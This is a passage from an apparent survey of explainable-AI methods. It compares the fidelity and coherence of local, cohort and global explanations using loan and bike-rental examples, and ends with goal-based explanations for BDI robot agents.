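Even without cancellation, a short account of a complicated model has to leave something out. Koriche's method measures how much. For a neural network trained on German credit data, the best three yes-or-no tests are whether the applicant has no checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. These tests sort applicants into eight groups. Two random applicants from the same group still get different predictions 24.7% of the time, where the worst possible figure is 50%. A surrogate that predicted the more common outcome for each group would therefore have a fidelity between 75% and 88%.

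An exhaustive check confirmed that no other three tests do better, so the loss comes from the limit of three and not from a poor search. Each extra test can only reduce the loss, but it doubles the number of kinds of cases a reader has to keep in mind.

An explanation can instead stay accurate by covering fewer cases, as anchors do. In the small model, "the slope is 10" is exactly right for a case with $g = +1$ but wrong for half of the other cases.

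Fidelity figures can hide this kind of failure even close to the explained case. LIME's fidelity is an average over a neighbourhood, but people tend to apply an explanation to cases that share the features listed in it. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared methods on both kinds of cases and found that the rankings differed. LIME had the better average fidelity on new samples but was less reliable among cases that shared the features in its explanation. Giving LIME more features did not fix this and sometimes made it worse.

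High fidelity doesn't guarantee a stable explanation either. *φ-Table* (2025) proves that a linear summary can reproduce a model perfectly and still divide the credit among features almost arbitrarily. Suppose the output is the sum of two features that have the same spread and a correlation of 0.99, so the right coefficients are 1 and 1. If the estimates of how strongly each feature varies with the output are off by just 0.01, in opposite directions, the coefficients become 2 and 0. Both versions reproduce more than 99% of the variation in the output, but the second gives one feature no role. The paper also proves that a summary can be very stable and have almost no fidelity.

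### Splitting the cases

Reporting two slopes, one for each value of $g$, solves the problem for the small model. Together the slopes are exact and easy to remember. *GRANITE* works through almost the same example, with $3x_1x_2$ in place of $10xg$.

The improvement is less clear-cut for real models. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, explained a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. One curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and adding a few splits raised this to 90.2%. For the small model, the figures would be 0% and 100%. Most of the gain came from the hour of the day. The network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. The global curve blends these into a pattern that fits neither kind of day.

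Their software keeps a split only if it adds at least one percentage point. Separate curves for the effect of working days at different hours would have added 5.5 points on their own, but they added nothing once the software had split the hour curve, because both splits describe the same interaction. The threshold is a sensible way to stop an explanation from growing. But the paper goes too far when it concludes that someone who studies the curves "understands 90.2% of the model's behavior". The curves reproduce that share of the variation, but the paper did not test how much of it a reader understands.

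### Defining and judging cohorts

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a good group explanation should achieve. It should resemble the local explanations of the group's members. It should also be *local to the group*, meaning that it doesn't change if the model changes only for cases outside the group. The groups should be few and should not overlap, and both the groups and their explanations should be stable.

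Most earlier methods compute all the local explanations and then cluster them. Meng and colleagues object that these explanations already contain information from outside the group. When $x$ is 0.5 and $g$ is +1, SHAP credits 2.5 to each feature if it uses all cases as the background. If it uses only cases with $g = +1$, then $x$ gets the full 5 and $g$ gets nothing, because $g$ doesn't vary within the group. The second attribution better explains differences within the group, but a reader can then learn about $g$ only from the group's description.

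CohEx therefore recomputes the explanations whenever the groups change. It looks for groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in X_j} \lVert \omega(X_j, x) - e_j \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\max(k - k^*, 0)}{|X|}}.$$

Here $\omega(X_j, x)$ is the attribution for case $x$ with only its own group as background, and $e_j$ is the group's average attribution. The second term penalises having more groups than $k^*$, the number the user expects. The algorithm starts from randomly chosen central cases, assigns every other case to the nearest one, recomputes the attributions, and adds or removes central cases to reduce the total. It repeats this process from several random starts and returns the best result.

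If SHAP uses the group itself as the background, the signed SHAP values for the whole group always add up to zero, so only their absolute values give a useful average.

In a simulated medical task with two features, age and family history, CohEx was the only method that found a group of patients for whom family history mattered more. The table shows the results on bike rentals, where every method produced four groups. Lower is better in the first three columns. The last column measures agreement between repeated runs, where 100% means identical groups and 0% means no more agreement than chance.

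| Method | Error within groups | Change when the model changes elsewhere | Change when one case joins | Agreement of groups across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Same clustering, no recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 2.60 | 39% |
| VINE, which clusters explanations | 0.66 | 3.60 | 3.08 | 80% |
| Decision-tree splits, adapted from *REPID* | 1.16 | 2.53 | 2.11 | 100% |

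CohEx's explanations are stable once its groups are fixed, but the groups differ a lot from run to run. On images of handwritten digits, agreement between runs was only 33%. Two analysts could run CohEx on the same model and put the same applicant in different groups.

The advantage in the first column is also less clear, because some of it probably comes from a change of scale. Each method's error is measured against its own attributions, and CohEx changes those attributions as it runs. SHAP values usually shrink when the background contains only similar cases, and smaller values have smaller squared errors.

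### Replacing local attributions with regional ones

Group explanations may also correct local ones. *Regional Explanations* argues that Shapley values and LIME credit features that the model doesn't use for the case in question. Its simplest example has six independent features:

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0 \\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

For a case where $X_6$ is negative, only $X_1$ and $X_2$ enter the sum. But the Shapley calculation adds the features in every order, and in half of those orders $X_3$ comes before $X_6$. In those orders, the calculation is still averaging over both formulas when it adds $X_3$, so $X_3$ gets some credit. Maria's clean payment record got credit in the same way.

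The proposed method, R-LOCO, works on groups from the start:

1. Train one model with all the features and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each case, record how much the prediction gets worse when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster cases for which the same features matter.
4. Give every case the average importance scores of its cluster, and assign new cases to the nearest cluster.

The researchers tested it on three artificial models where they knew which features each prediction used. The table shows the share of those features that each method ranked at the top. It leaves out the features that switch between formulas.

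| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering by the inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global importance score | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

These differences are large and depend mostly on finding the right regions. The paper proves that if a cluster lies wholly inside one region, its scores depend only on the formula used there. If some members belong to other regions, the error grows in proportion to their share of the cluster.

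The test favours R-LOCO because all three models consist of separate formulas with sharp boundaries. It also penalises Shapley values for measuring something different. They compare a case with a background that includes cases from the other region, and $X_3$ can be relevant to that comparison. On two real datasets, the researchers instead set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the predictions worsened. R-LOCO was best on diabetes data. On California house prices, it was best for the top three features, but a method that splits cases with decision trees was slightly better beyond those three.

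R-LOCO fails on the cancellation example. When $x$ is 0.5, the output is 5 or −5, depending on $g$. If either feature is removed, the best prediction is 0, so the squared error is 25 for both features and both values of $g$. The clustering algorithm therefore cannot separate cases with opposite slopes.

The paper acknowledges this, using the equivalent model $X_2 \cdot \text{sgn}(X_1)$, and suggests also recording the signed change in the prediction. It concludes that the two groups then separate easily, but this seems wrong. A case with $x = 0.5$ and $g = +1$ and a case with $x = -0.5$ and $g = -1$ both have an output of 5 and the same recorded numbers, although their slopes are opposite. The extra information would sort cases by whether the output is positive, while clustering by slope would separate the two groups.

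R-LOCO's scores also don't show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Maria could learn from them that debt matters for people like her, but not that hers was too high.

### Advice for one person, a group or everyone

Counterfactuals can cover groups too. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, produce all three levels with one formula. The altered version of person $n$ is

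$$x'_n = x_n + m_n\, d_{c(n)},$$

where $c(n)$ is the person's group, $d_{c(n)}$ is the direction of change that the group shares, and $m_n$ is how far this person has to go. If everyone has a group of their own, the results are ordinary local counterfactuals. If there is only one group, everybody gets the same direction. In between, the program chooses the groups, directions and distances together. It rewards small changes that reach the desired outcome, and penalises unrealistic combinations of features, near-identical directions and a large number of groups.

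The bank's loan model requires two directions of change, because low earners need less debt to be approved and higher earners need fewer late payments. A single direction that combined both could get everyone approved, but for each applicant it would include a change that has no effect on their approval.

Furman and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. The table shows results for three of them, with a neural network as the model. Success is the share of cases that reach the desired outcome, and distance is the average size of the change.

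| Dataset | One direction: success, distance | Groups: number, success, distance | Individual: success, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 100%, 0.38 | 4.4, 100%, 0.36 | 100%, 0.32 |
| Home-equity credit | 100%, 0.36 | 17, 100%, 0.48 | 100%, 0.47 |
| Two interlocking crescents | 91%, 0.45 | 11, 100%, 0.46 | 100%, 0.30 |

In the law school data, the changes get smaller as the advice becomes more personal, as expected. In the credit data, 17 groups were no improvement on a single direction, which required smaller changes and produced more realistic profiles by the paper's measure. Individual advice should be able to match any shared direction, so the program must have either found a worse solution or allowed larger changes to make the profiles more realistic.

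They also compared their groups with those of a rival method, T-CREx. On the credit data, T-CREx needed 27 groups and succeeded for 94% of applicants, but the average change it recommended was only 0.07. Many applicants might prefer such advice, which is much easier to follow but occasionally fails.

A more practical test used five financial indicators that people can alter fairly quickly, and most could change in only one direction. For example, the share of available credit in use could only fall. The program found six groups. Some mainly needed more accounts in good standing, while others needed to reduce their revolving debt. A bank could use a list like this to see what its model requires of different customers, which would be hard to see from thousands of separate letters.

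### How many groups, and who chooses them?

In every method, the user partly controls the number of groups by setting an expected number, a penalty or a minimum gain. The right number depends on how abruptly the model's behaviour changes. In the small model, two groups are enough because $g$ has only two values. If $g$ could take any value between −1 and 1, the slope would vary continuously. Dividing that range into $m$ equal bands, each with its own slope, would leave $1/m^2$ of the variation unexplained. Two groups would leave 25%, four about 6%, and ten 1%.

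*GRANITE* reports a similar pattern for three kinds of model of the bike data. It measured how far the curves for single cases differ from the average curve. One level of splits left 26% to 30% of this difference, two levels left 10% to 12%, and three levels, which allow up to eight groups, left 3% or 4%. The paper warns that smooth effects may need too many groups to be readable. It suggests showing how pairs of features act together, which reduced the splits on the bike data to one, between working days and other days.

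The shape of the groups also matters. A rule such as "income below €30,000 and debt above €5,000" defines a box-shaped group, which is easy to put into words. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) compared boxes with spheres, flat boundaries and curved quadratic surfaces. On German credit data, quadratic surfaces gave the best overall balance between including the right cases and excluding the others, but a loan officer would struggle to explain one to an applicant.

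Whoever chooses the features that define the groups can decide which effects stay hidden. In the small model, splitting cases by anything unrelated to $g$ leaves an average slope of 0 in every group. An auditor checking for discrimination needs groups based on sex or district, even if other groups would fit the model better. A bank free to choose could pick groups in which the unfavourable effects cancel out.

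Borders between groups create another difficulty. An applicant who earns €29,999 and one who earns €30,001 get different group explanations. This is correct for the bank's model, which changes its rule at €30,000. In a model that changes gradually, the grouping alone would cause the same jump. R-LOCO sets aside cases equally close to two groups as "undecidable", but a case just to one side of the border gets that group's explanation with no warning.

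*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) has a promising way to find groups that don't depend on a single run. It refits its local models 100 times with small disturbances to the data and clusters them each time. It then counts how often each pair of cases ends up in the same cluster, and uses those counts as a measure of similarity in a final round of clustering. The paper uses this method to explain the fuel economy of 157 cars in three groups. The counts could also be used to warn people near the border between groups, since someone who joins one group in 55 runs and another in 45 doesn't clearly belong to either.

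### Which level is harder to compute?

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for some formal kinds of explanation, explaining a whole model takes less work than explaining one decision.

One of these is the *sufficient reason*, a set of features that is enough to settle the output. Let $x_S$ be the values of the features in the set $S$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of cases. For a required probability $\delta$, the set $S$ is a local sufficient reason for case $x$ if

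$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr] \ge \delta.$$

The set $S$ is a global sufficient reason if the same probability, averaged over all cases $x$, is at least $\delta$. In both versions, $S$ is *subset-minimal* if no smaller set inside it qualifies.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that when $\delta = 1$, the global version has exactly one subset-minimal answer, which consists of every feature that ever affects the output. For the loan model, that answer is income, debt and late payments. Lower values of $\delta$ allow shorter answers, but there may be an enormous number of them.

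A small example shows why averaging helps. A fraud filter checks whether the buyer is abroad and whether the delivery address is abroad. Each is true of 10% of payments, independently of the other. The filter accepts a payment if the two answers match. The table shows the probability of getting the same result when only some features are known, first for one payment where both answers are yes, then averaged over all payments.

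| Features known | This payment | Average over all payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 70% |
| Either one | 10% | 82% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Suppose $\delta$ is 80%. For this payment the empty set qualifies, because the filter accepts 82% of payments anyway. But a program that starts with both features and tries removing one finds that the probability falls to 10%. It stops there and misses the smaller answer. On average over all payments, more information never hurts. The global score equals

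$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y \Pr(f = y \mid x_S)^2\Bigr],$$

and learning another feature can only raise an average of squares like this one or leave it unchanged. A program can therefore remove features one at a time until no removal is possible, and the result is certain to be subset-minimal.

This takes a reasonable amount of time only if the program can compute the score quickly. Bassan and colleagues show that it can for decision trees with independent features, and for any model that predicts quickly, including neural networks, if a fixed dataset stands in for the distribution of cases. Under the same conditions, the local problem is NP-hard. They also show that a simple search for the smallest possible global set, rather than a subset-minimal one, gets within a limited factor of the best answer, assuming independent features and a fixed dataset. No such guarantee is possible for the local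 version, even with a dataset of one case, unless P equals NP. However, with $\delta = 1$, a program can quickly find a subset-minimal local reason for a decision tree.

These hardness results assume only that P and NP are different, which remains an open question. Refuting a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis about how long the logic problem 3-SAT takes to solve, would not affect them. Koriche cites a related proof that finding small local reasons stays hard even when they may contain only a few features, but this proof needs a stronger assumption than a difference between P and NP.

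Relying on a fixed dataset is a bigger practical concern. Koriche objects that a dataset covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so an explanation fitted to it may miss the model's real logic. In an extreme case, each of the bank's 1,000 applicants has a different account number. That number alone is then a perfect global sufficient reason on the dataset, even if the model never uses it, because only one applicant matches each number and so the predictions always agree.

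Koriche's own method assumes independent features but considers every possible combination of their values. This lets it find features that are useful only together, which a step-by-step search, adding one feature at a time, can miss. For example, neither $x$ nor $g$ alone helps predict whether $10xg$ is positive, so a step-by-step search has no reason to add either. On artificial tasks with a similar difficulty, the step-by-step search usually failed when it needed three or more features, while Koriche's method succeeded in all 40 runs. On nine real datasets, Koriche's method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the step-by-step search in 211, though the latter's results were always close to the best. The step-by-step search finished in a fraction of a second, whereas Koriche's method took between 4 and 41 minutes to find five features on the datasets with reported times.

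None of this makes global reasons more useful to people. The list "income, debt and late payments" would not tell Maria why the bank refused her. The score is also an average, like an anchor's precision, so it can hide a small group of applicants for whom the listed features do little to determine the decision.

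## When do explanations at different levels contradict each other?

The local explanation for Maria's rejection is that she owes more than €5,000. The best one-condition summary of the whole model uses only late payments, and under that rule she would have been approved. Whether these explanations contradict each other depends on which cases each is meant to cover and whether it allows exceptions.

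### Contradictions and exceptions

The bank approves Ben, who earns €40,000, owes €6,000 and has never paid late. The reason it gave for refusing Maria, that she owes more than €5,000, also applies to him. If owing that much was supposed to be enough for a refusal, Ben's approval contradicts the bank's explanation.

The late-payment summary has a fidelity of 88%, so an auditor who knows that figure should expect exceptions like Maria. Her case would contradict the summary only if the bank had presented it as a rule that always holds.

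For rules without exceptions, coherence has an exact definition. Let $S_e$ be the set of cases that an explanation $e$ is meant to cover, and let $e(x)$ be the decision it implies for a case $x$. Two explanations $e$ and $e'$ are coherent if

$$e(x) = e'(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in S_e \cap S_{e'}.$$

This extends a condition that Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, set for single decisions. If a model decides two cases differently, no possible case may satisfy the reasons for both. The wider definition takes three forms:

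- *Across similar cases*, $e$ and $e'$ explain two decisions by the same model. If the bank says that it approved Ben because he has at most two late payments, his reason clashes with Maria's, since both of them meet both reasons.
- *Between levels*, $e$ explains one decision and $e'$ explains a group or the whole model.
- *Over time*, $e$ explains the model before an update and $e'$ explains it afterwards. Both can be true even if they conflict, because they describe different models.

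An attribution for one person's decision doesn't imply what the decision would be for anyone else, so researchers usually compare attributions by how similar they are. One example is MAME's lemma that explanations never become less similar at higher levels. Disagreement between two methods about one decision is a separate problem.

Coherence can also be a matter of degree. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose two measures in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. *Consistency* is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision. *Sufficiency* is the probability that another case for which the stated reason is true gets the same decision, whatever explanation it received.

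Suppose the bank gives the reason "debt above €5,000" only to the 140 low earners it refuses for their debt. The model refuses everyone who receives this reason, so the reason's consistency is 100%. But the model refuses only 48% of all applicants who owe more than €5,000, so the reason's sufficiency is 48%. Both figures depend on who applies. If high earners stopped applying, the sufficiency would rise to 100% without any change to the model.

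Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP, unlike LIME, is perfectly consistent, because its numbers add up to the output, so two people with the same numbers must get the same output. They don't calculate sufficiency for either method because it is unclear when one person's attribution applies to somebody else. They also show that sampling cases can't verify an unknown method's consistency if almost every case gets its own explanation, because there are no cases with the same explanation to compare.

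### Must a local explanation hold elsewhere?

The bank could reply that it never told Maria anything about Ben. It explained one decision, and debt did make the difference in her case. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, accept part of this defence. They agree that an explanation of a single decision does not in itself have to be consistent with anything else, but object that people don't read it as applying to that decision alone.

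Jacovi and colleagues start from research in cognitive science, which finds that people use explanations to generalise and to predict. Someone who learns why a model made one decision forms a mental model and applies it to the next case. They therefore call an explanation successful if the person's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations don't contradict it. They consider the label "local" potentially misleading because it describes how a method works but not what a person concludes from it.

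One example is a model that rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive. If an attribution highlights "Mexican", a reader might conclude that the model responds to national cuisines, or to any kind of food. "Best Indian" would test the first idea and "Best fish" the second, but the attribution doesn't show which is right, so the reader has to guess and may be wrong about the next review. The same can happen with the reasons a language model writes for its own answers.

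The earlier test of LIME with students fits this argument. The students could decline to predict a new case, but after seeing a single explanation they usually made a prediction and were often wrong.

But it is not always reasonable to expect explanations to be coherent. The loan model treats debt differently at different incomes, so an explanation that gave debt the same role for Maria and Ben would be false for at least one of them. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a man who praises a Fiat 500 for being small and later says he would like a Humvee. He may want a small car only because parking at work is difficult.

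The bank can meet both concerns by stating when its reason applies. "You earn less than €30,000 and owe more than €5,000" still explains only Maria's refusal, but Ben's case no longer contradicts it. A local explanation only has to be true locally, as long as the reader can tell where it stops applying. The argument by Jacovi and colleagues is therefore strong against LIME, whose formulas don't include such limits, and much weaker against anchors.

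Their own standard also has a weakness, because whether an explanation meets it depends on how many cases a person sees. Maria may never meet Ben, so an explanation that cites only her debt could satisfy her indefinitely but not satisfy a loan officer who handles both files. Jacovi and colleagues accept that the search for contradictions has to stop somewhere, and they expect people to correct their mental models by asking more questions. A developer can realistically do that, but an applicant who receives one letter is less able to.

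### Rules that no past case contradicts

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, rule out contradictions like Ben's by checking each reason against all the data. A rule qualifies as an explanation of Maria's refusal only if it is true of her, is simple enough to read, and covers no past applicant whom the model approved. Their program finds one in three steps:

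1. List conditions based on Maria's own values, such as "income at most €24,000" and "debt at least €6,000".
2. Choose the smallest set of conditions such that every approved applicant fails at least one.
3. Loosen the thresholds to cover more people, stopping before the rule would include anyone the model approved.

The debt condition excludes the low earners whom the bank approved, but not Ben. Adding the income condition excludes him too. Loosening the combined rule then gives the same rule as Maria's anchor.

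The second step is NP-hard in general, but it was manageable in practice. Rudin and Shaposhnik tested several kinds of model on 9,871 home-equity credit applications. On average, their rules had 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 people. Each rule took less than 30 seconds to find. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example from the same data in which the model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving credit burden above 73.

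Requiring perfect agreement leaves some applicants with rules that cover few people. A tenth of the rules covered 29 people or fewer. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) relaxes the requirement slightly so that rules can cover more people, but the rules then become summaries with exceptions again.

The guarantee is also limited to cases in the data. Suppose a small branch has never had an applicant who earns at least €30,000 and owes more than €5,000. Two rules then fit all its past cases: "refuse if debt is above €5,000" and "approve if income is at least €30,000 and there are at most two late payments". The first applicant like Ben will meet the conditions of both rules, which will then give opposite decisions.

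Amgoud and colleagues prove that solving this problem requires a trade-off. A program that explains each decision by some of the case's own feature values, and checks those reasons only against a sample, cannot guarantee all three of these properties: every case gets an explanation, no two explanations clash on any possible case, and no explanation includes a condition the sample shows to be unnecessary. The branch could give longer reasons. In the extreme, it could list everything in an applicant's file, which can't clash with anyone else's list but explains very little. Checking reasons against every possible case also prevents clashes, but it is intractable for models in general.

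### One decomposition for every level

Another way to secure coherence is to derive all the explanations from one source. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, split the model's function into a sum of components:

$$f(x) = m_0 + \sum_{k} m_k(x_k) + \sum_{j<k} m_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + m_{1 \dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d).$$

Here $m_0$ is a constant, $m_k$ is the *main effect* of feature $k$, and $m_{jk}$ is what features $j$ and $k$ contribute together beyond their main effects. Many such splits are possible, so Hiabu and colleagues add a condition on the components' averages that leaves exactly one. With that split, a feature's partial dependence plot shows $m_0 + m_k(x_k)$, and its SHAP value is

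$$\phi_k(x) = m_k(x_k) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne k} m_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + \frac{1}{d}\, m_{1 \dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d).$$

Each interaction is divided equally among the features involved. The global plot and the local attribution therefore come from the same components.

For the earlier score of $20a + 10b + 30ab$, with the same baseline as before, the components are the three terms. An applicant with both features gets $20 + 15 = 35$ for the job, and one with only a job gets 20. These numbers are consistent because the job's main effect is 20 in both cases, and the first applicant also gets half of the interaction, $30ab$.

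The same method resolves an apparent conflict between levels in a model of bike rentals. The working-day feature has no main effect, so its global plot is flat, but its SHAP values for particular hours are not zero. This is again because the feature interacts with the time of day, and the interaction's effects at different hours cancel out in the average.

Cancellation can also happen within a single case. For the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$ has a SHAP value of 0 for the first feature. The decomposition splits this 0 into a main effect of +0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4.

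Because all the explanations draw on the same components, removing one changes every level at once. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries that rose by one unit per weekly hour worked. Men received 20 extra units and also worked ten hours more on average. The median difference between the model's predictions for men and women was 29.79. Retraining without sex as a feature left it at 29.79, because working hours served as a proxy for sex. Deleting every component that involved sex reduced it to 10.57, close to the 10 units due to the difference in working hours.

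In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) define *n-Shapley values*, which range from an ordinary attribution to a full decomposition. These assign a number to every set of up to $n$ features. With $n = 1$ they are ordinary Shapley values, and with $n = d$ they are the complete set of components. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that order $n$ is enough to recover any model whose interactions involve at most $n$ features. Ordinary Shapley values therefore fully describe only models without interactions. In other models, two people of the same age can have different Shapley values for age, and this scatter disappears only when the explanation represents all the interactions.

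Listing every component can make the explanation very long. A model with $d$ features can have $2^d - 1$ components besides the constant, which is 7 for the loan model but more than eight million for the 23 features in the home-equity data. If a model combines features only in pairs, 276 components are enough, and the software by Hiabu and colleagues uses such limits in tree-based models. But Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting incomes relied on interactions among many features, so an explanation that stops at pairs to stay readable would leave out part of that model.

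In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) make comparisons between groups agree by calculating them all through a single reference group. They describe the difference between two groups as the change that would turn one into the other. If moving from group A to B takes €1,000 off the debt and moving from B to C takes off another €2,000, then moving from A to C must take off €3,000.

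### Keeping explanations consistent after an update

Suppose the bank tells Maria in March that it would have approved her with a debt of €5,000. She pays off €1,000 and applies again in June. By then the bank has retrained the model, which now refuses low earners who owe more than €4,000, so it refuses her again. Both explanations were true when the bank gave them, but Maria has good reason to feel misled.

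Dix and colleagues propose four strategies for such situations:

- *Highlight* the inconsistency. The bank keeps a record of past explanations and tells Maria that the new decision departs from the one in March.
- *Explain* it. The bank also shows what changed, for instance new training data about borrowers who owed between €4,000 and €5,000 and did not repay.
- *Constrain* the new model. The bank adds artificial applicants similar to Maria to the training data, with outcomes that match the March explanation.
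- *Ensure* consistency. The bank turns the March explanation into a decision rule and uses it instead of the model for anyone sufficiently similar to Maria.

Under the last strategy, the bank would store a rule and a neighbourhood, together called a *patch*, each time it explained a decision. If a new applicant fell inside a patch, the bank would apply that patch's rule. The model would decide all other cases, and each of those decisions would create another patch. Dix and colleagues point out that patches can overlap and conflict, and that decisions near the edges of patches may become unstable when the model changes.

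A more basic difficulty is that this strategy makes explanations reliable by changing decisions to fit them. If the March rule was a poor approximation of the model, the bank would keep repeating the rule's mistakes, and the order in which people applied could affect who got a loan. The bank would in effect be using a new model and would have to test it as one. Highlighting and explaining a change are safer because they do not alter the decisions.

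*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a way to look for advice that still holds after a model is updated. The tool represents decision trees as linear constraints and can query several trees together, including versions from before and after retraining. For Maria, it could combine "debt at most €5,000" with "debt at most €4,000" and return the second. This works only once the new model exists, and for models that are not decision trees, it also depends on a high-fidelity surrogate tree.

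Old explanations can become less accurate even if what a model is meant to detect stays the same. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of transactions and trained new versions on each of four later periods. More than half of the input features changed significantly in every period, but their relationship to fraud did not detectably change. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its five top-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the detector's score moved. Explanations from the older model still identified features that mattered to a retrained one, but they were consistently less faithful than new explanations. The gap did not grow over time. The study covers only one dataset and one type of detector, but it supports producing new explanations after each update.

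*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score for how little an explanation changes between versions of a model, $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the old and new explanations of the same case. A score of 1 means the two explanations are identical. This is a good sign only if the model's reasons also stayed the same, since an explanation that didn't depend on the model at all could score 1 every time.

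### Coherent and wrong

The earlier loan model decides only by postcode, but the late-payment rule matched all its past decisions. No past case therefore contradicts the local explanation "Refused because of more than two late payments". The same rule also describes every group of applicants and the model as a whole. The explanations at all levels agree with each other and with the past decisions, but none gives the actual reason, which is the applicant's postcode.

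Rudin and Shaposhnik use the term "summary-explanation" because a rule can hold whether or not the model uses the features in it. In data on reoffending, for example, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule about race might summarise the predictions of a model that doesn't use race. The late-payment rule could also meet the standard set by Jacovi and colleagues, who treat correctness as useful but not necessary. A loan officer who believed the rule would have a coherent mental model until the decision on an unusual applicant contradicted it.

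A contradiction is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If Ben's approval conflicts with the reason given for Maria's decision, either that reason or its stated limits must be wrong. But explanations that agree may share a mistake, especially if they are based on the same outputs for the same applicants.

Functional decomposition can detect this mistake because it also uses the model's outputs for combinations that don't occur in the data, such as a punctual payer in a refused postcode. It would give the postcode all the credit. Hiabu and colleagues consider SHAP's reliance on such inputs a problem, because two models that agree on every real case can get different SHAP values. This helps an auditor who needs to tell those two models apart, but a dishonest company could also exploit it. Hiabu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers used SHAP's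 reliance on unrealistic inputs to hide how much a model depended on a protected feature.

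## How is an action explained by goals that were built into the agent?

The late-payment rule misled people because they had inferred it from the loan model's outputs. With some agents, nobody has to infer the reasons, because programmers wrote the goals that the software uses to choose actions.

Suppose the rescue robot lifts a beam. An operator who keeps asking why can learn that the robot lifts the beam to clear a path, clears the path to reach the victim, and reaches the victim to save lives. Each answer explains the same movement by a more distant purpose, until the chain ends at a goal that the designers set.

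### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known agents of this kind are *BDI agents*, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of how people plan. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent takes to be true, desires as outcomes it could pursue, and intentions as the desires it has chosen to pursue. An agent may have conflicting desires, but its intentions must be compatible with each other.

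These everyday words refer to ordinary data. The robot's "belief" that the beam weighs 30 kilograms is a stored entry that new sensor readings can change. Programmers also write a library of plans. In the formal model of Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, a plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet, and a list of steps. A step can be an action or a smaller goal with plans of its own, so goals and plans form a tree. The robot's tree might look like this:

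- Save lives (do both steps in order)
  - Reach the victim (choose one)
    - Take the short route, if the passage is stable (do both steps in order)
      - Clear the path (choose one)
        - Lift the beam, if it weighs less than 40 kilograms
        - Cut the beam, if the cutter has charge
      - Drive through
    - Take the long route, if it is open
    - Wait for a rescue crew, if one is nearby
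  - Give first aid

Suppose the passage is stable, the beam weighs 30 kilograms, the cutter has charge and the long route is open, but no crew is nearby. The designers have also set two preferences. The robot prefers the short route because it is faster, and prefers lifting to cutting because cutting throws sparks.

### Reading an explanation off the tree

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, based their method on research by the psychologist Bertram Malle into how people explain what they do. Malle found that people give desires, beliefs and *valuings*, which are likes and dislikes. In the tree, valuings become preferences between options. To explain why the robot lifted the beam, the program goes through four steps:

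1. It collects the goals above the action. It skips any goal that offers a choice, because the option the robot chose is more informative. This leaves "take the short route" and "save lives".
2. It adds the beliefs that made the chosen options available, here that the beam weighs less than 40 kilograms and that the passage is stable.
3. It adds the beliefs that ruled out other options, here that no crew is nearby.
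4. It adds a preference for each available option that the robot passed over. The robot prefers lifting to cutting, and the short route to the long one.

This gives seven reasons for one movement. The first step leaves out "clear the path", which is probably the answer most people would give first. The method can also generate the explanation that the robot lifted the beam to drive through later, or that it had already tried another option and failed.

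The explanation must use the beliefs the robot had when it acted, which may have changed since. BDI agents therefore typically keep a log of their past beliefs, goals and actions (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*).

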